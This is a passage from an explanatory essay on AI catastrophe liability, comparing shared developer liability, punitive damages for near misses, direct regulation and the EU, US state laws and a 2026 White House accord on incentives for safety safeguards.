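In the example, the responsible developer would pay $500 billion and the others $4.5 trillion, if they were worth enough. The responsible developer has no more to lose than before, so its incentive doesn't change. But the safeguard would now be worth about $4 billion a year to its rivals, who would want it installed even if they had to pay for it. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring one another, sharing safety tools and agreeing on minimum standards. The law could exempt these agreements from antitrust rules.

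Sharing the bill with other developers might make a developer more careless. Friedman's main answer is that the others could pay only after the responsible developer has lost everything. He adds that the public already bears these costs, and that developers would be better placed than the public to press a careless rival to improve.

The nuclear industry has tried something similar. Trout notes that in 1975 Congress made every American nuclear operator share the cost of a major accident at any plant, with payment due only after the accident. Operators didn't set up effective self-regulation until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The prospect of paying for someone else's accident seems to have been too remote to motivate them, as a distant loss of reputation can be.

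Free-riding is also a problem. If ten rivals share the liability equally, the safeguard is worth about $405 million a year to each, so no single rival will pay $1 billion for it. At least three would have to agree to split the cost. They would also need access to the careless developer's internal information to know that it lacked the safeguard. After an accident, the rivals would have billions of dollars at stake and therefore a reason to help the developer that caused it deny fault, as other plant owners pressed for a settlement in the Three Mile Island lawsuit. And as Friedman acknowledges, the threat means little if courts rarely hold any developer liable.

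### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts punish developers for small accidents that could have been much worse. If an AI agent caused $100 million of damage because of a fault that could also have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk while the developer could still pay them.

If there are 100 such near misses for every $5 trillion catastrophe, damages of $50 billion per near miss would give the developer the right incentive. A developer worth $500 billion could pay that, but not $5 trillion. This is probably the most direct solution to the judgment-proof problem that courts could adopt, and near misses are common enough for developers to experience the penalty.

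Trout has four objections. The damages might violate the constitutional right to due process. Near misses that clearly foreshadow a catastrophe might be hard to find. Juries would have to guess how likely the catastrophe had been. Developers also might not understand which dangers they had to fix, and might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work. The first objection is serious because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual damages. For an accident that did $100 million of harm, that ratio would give $900 million instead of $50 billion.

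The penalty would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. A developer that discovers a break-in nobody else has noticed could avoid $50 billion of damages by staying quiet. OpenAI found many of the incidents it reported in 2026 through its own search, and it would have had much less reason to search if each discovery could cost it billions. Courts could reduce the penalty for developers that promptly report their own near misses, but the reduction would have to be large, which would weaken the deterrent. The same law would therefore need to make hiding near misses difficult, through audits and whistleblower protection.

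### Acting before harm

A regulator can also require precautions directly and stop a developer from selling a model without them. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from a model, a required safeguard costs $1 billion, and the regulator will halt sales for a year if it catches the developer without the safeguard. The developer will buy the safeguard if the chance of being caught is above 5%. It will do so even if it doesn't believe a catastrophe is possible, and regardless of whether one would cost $5 trillion or $50 trillion.

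Ramakrishnan concludes that liability is inadequate without regulation that gives the government, or credibly neutral outside experts, the power to make sure that developers investigate and reduce the dangers of their own models. Society depends on developers to discover those dangers, and liability discourages them from looking.

A regulator can't verify a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 any more easily than the developer can, but it can require safeguards that it can check, such as limits on what an agent can access, staff who monitor it and a way to shut it down. It would also have to update its rules as the technology changes. Friedman gives the example of a rule that applies only to models above a certain size, which would become too narrow once smaller models could do the same dangerous things.

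Regulators can also come to rely on the companies they regulate. The US aviation regulator let Boeing carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and it missed the danger in the software that contributed to the two crashes. AI regulators would be tempted to do the same, because most AI experts work for developers. Regulation has drawbacks too. If a regulator holds back a safe medical model for a year, some patients will suffer, although they may never be identified.

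No developer currently needs permission from the EU, California or New York to release a general-purpose model. The California and New York laws mainly require the largest developers to publish safety plans. California can fine a developer that doesn't follow its plan, which makes promises more credible but also encourages developers to promise less.

The EU goes further by requiring the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the largest risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. Trout cites a projection that OpenAI's revenue would reach $13 billion in 2025. At 3% of the previous year's turnover, its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $390 million, or less than 0.01% of the harm in a $5 trillion catastrophe. If OpenAI's revenue reaches $70 billion in a year, the maximum will rise to $2.1 billion.

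The fine can work even if it is smaller than the harm, because the Commission can impose it for carelessness before any accident. A $2.1 billion fine would make the $1 billion safeguard worth buying if the yearly chance of being fined were above 48%. A $390 million fine wouldn't, even if it were certain. The Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market is probably the stronger threat, because a developer could lose far more in sales than it would pay in fines. The Commission hasn't yet shown whether it would use that power against a model that many European businesses depend on.

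President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

A company that breaks the accord therefore mainly risks its reputation, including with the government, which is a large customer. This means the accord protects least against the failures that reputation already deters poorly. The external auditor could help by finding problems that outsiders would otherwise miss, but customers and officials can react only if they see the findings.
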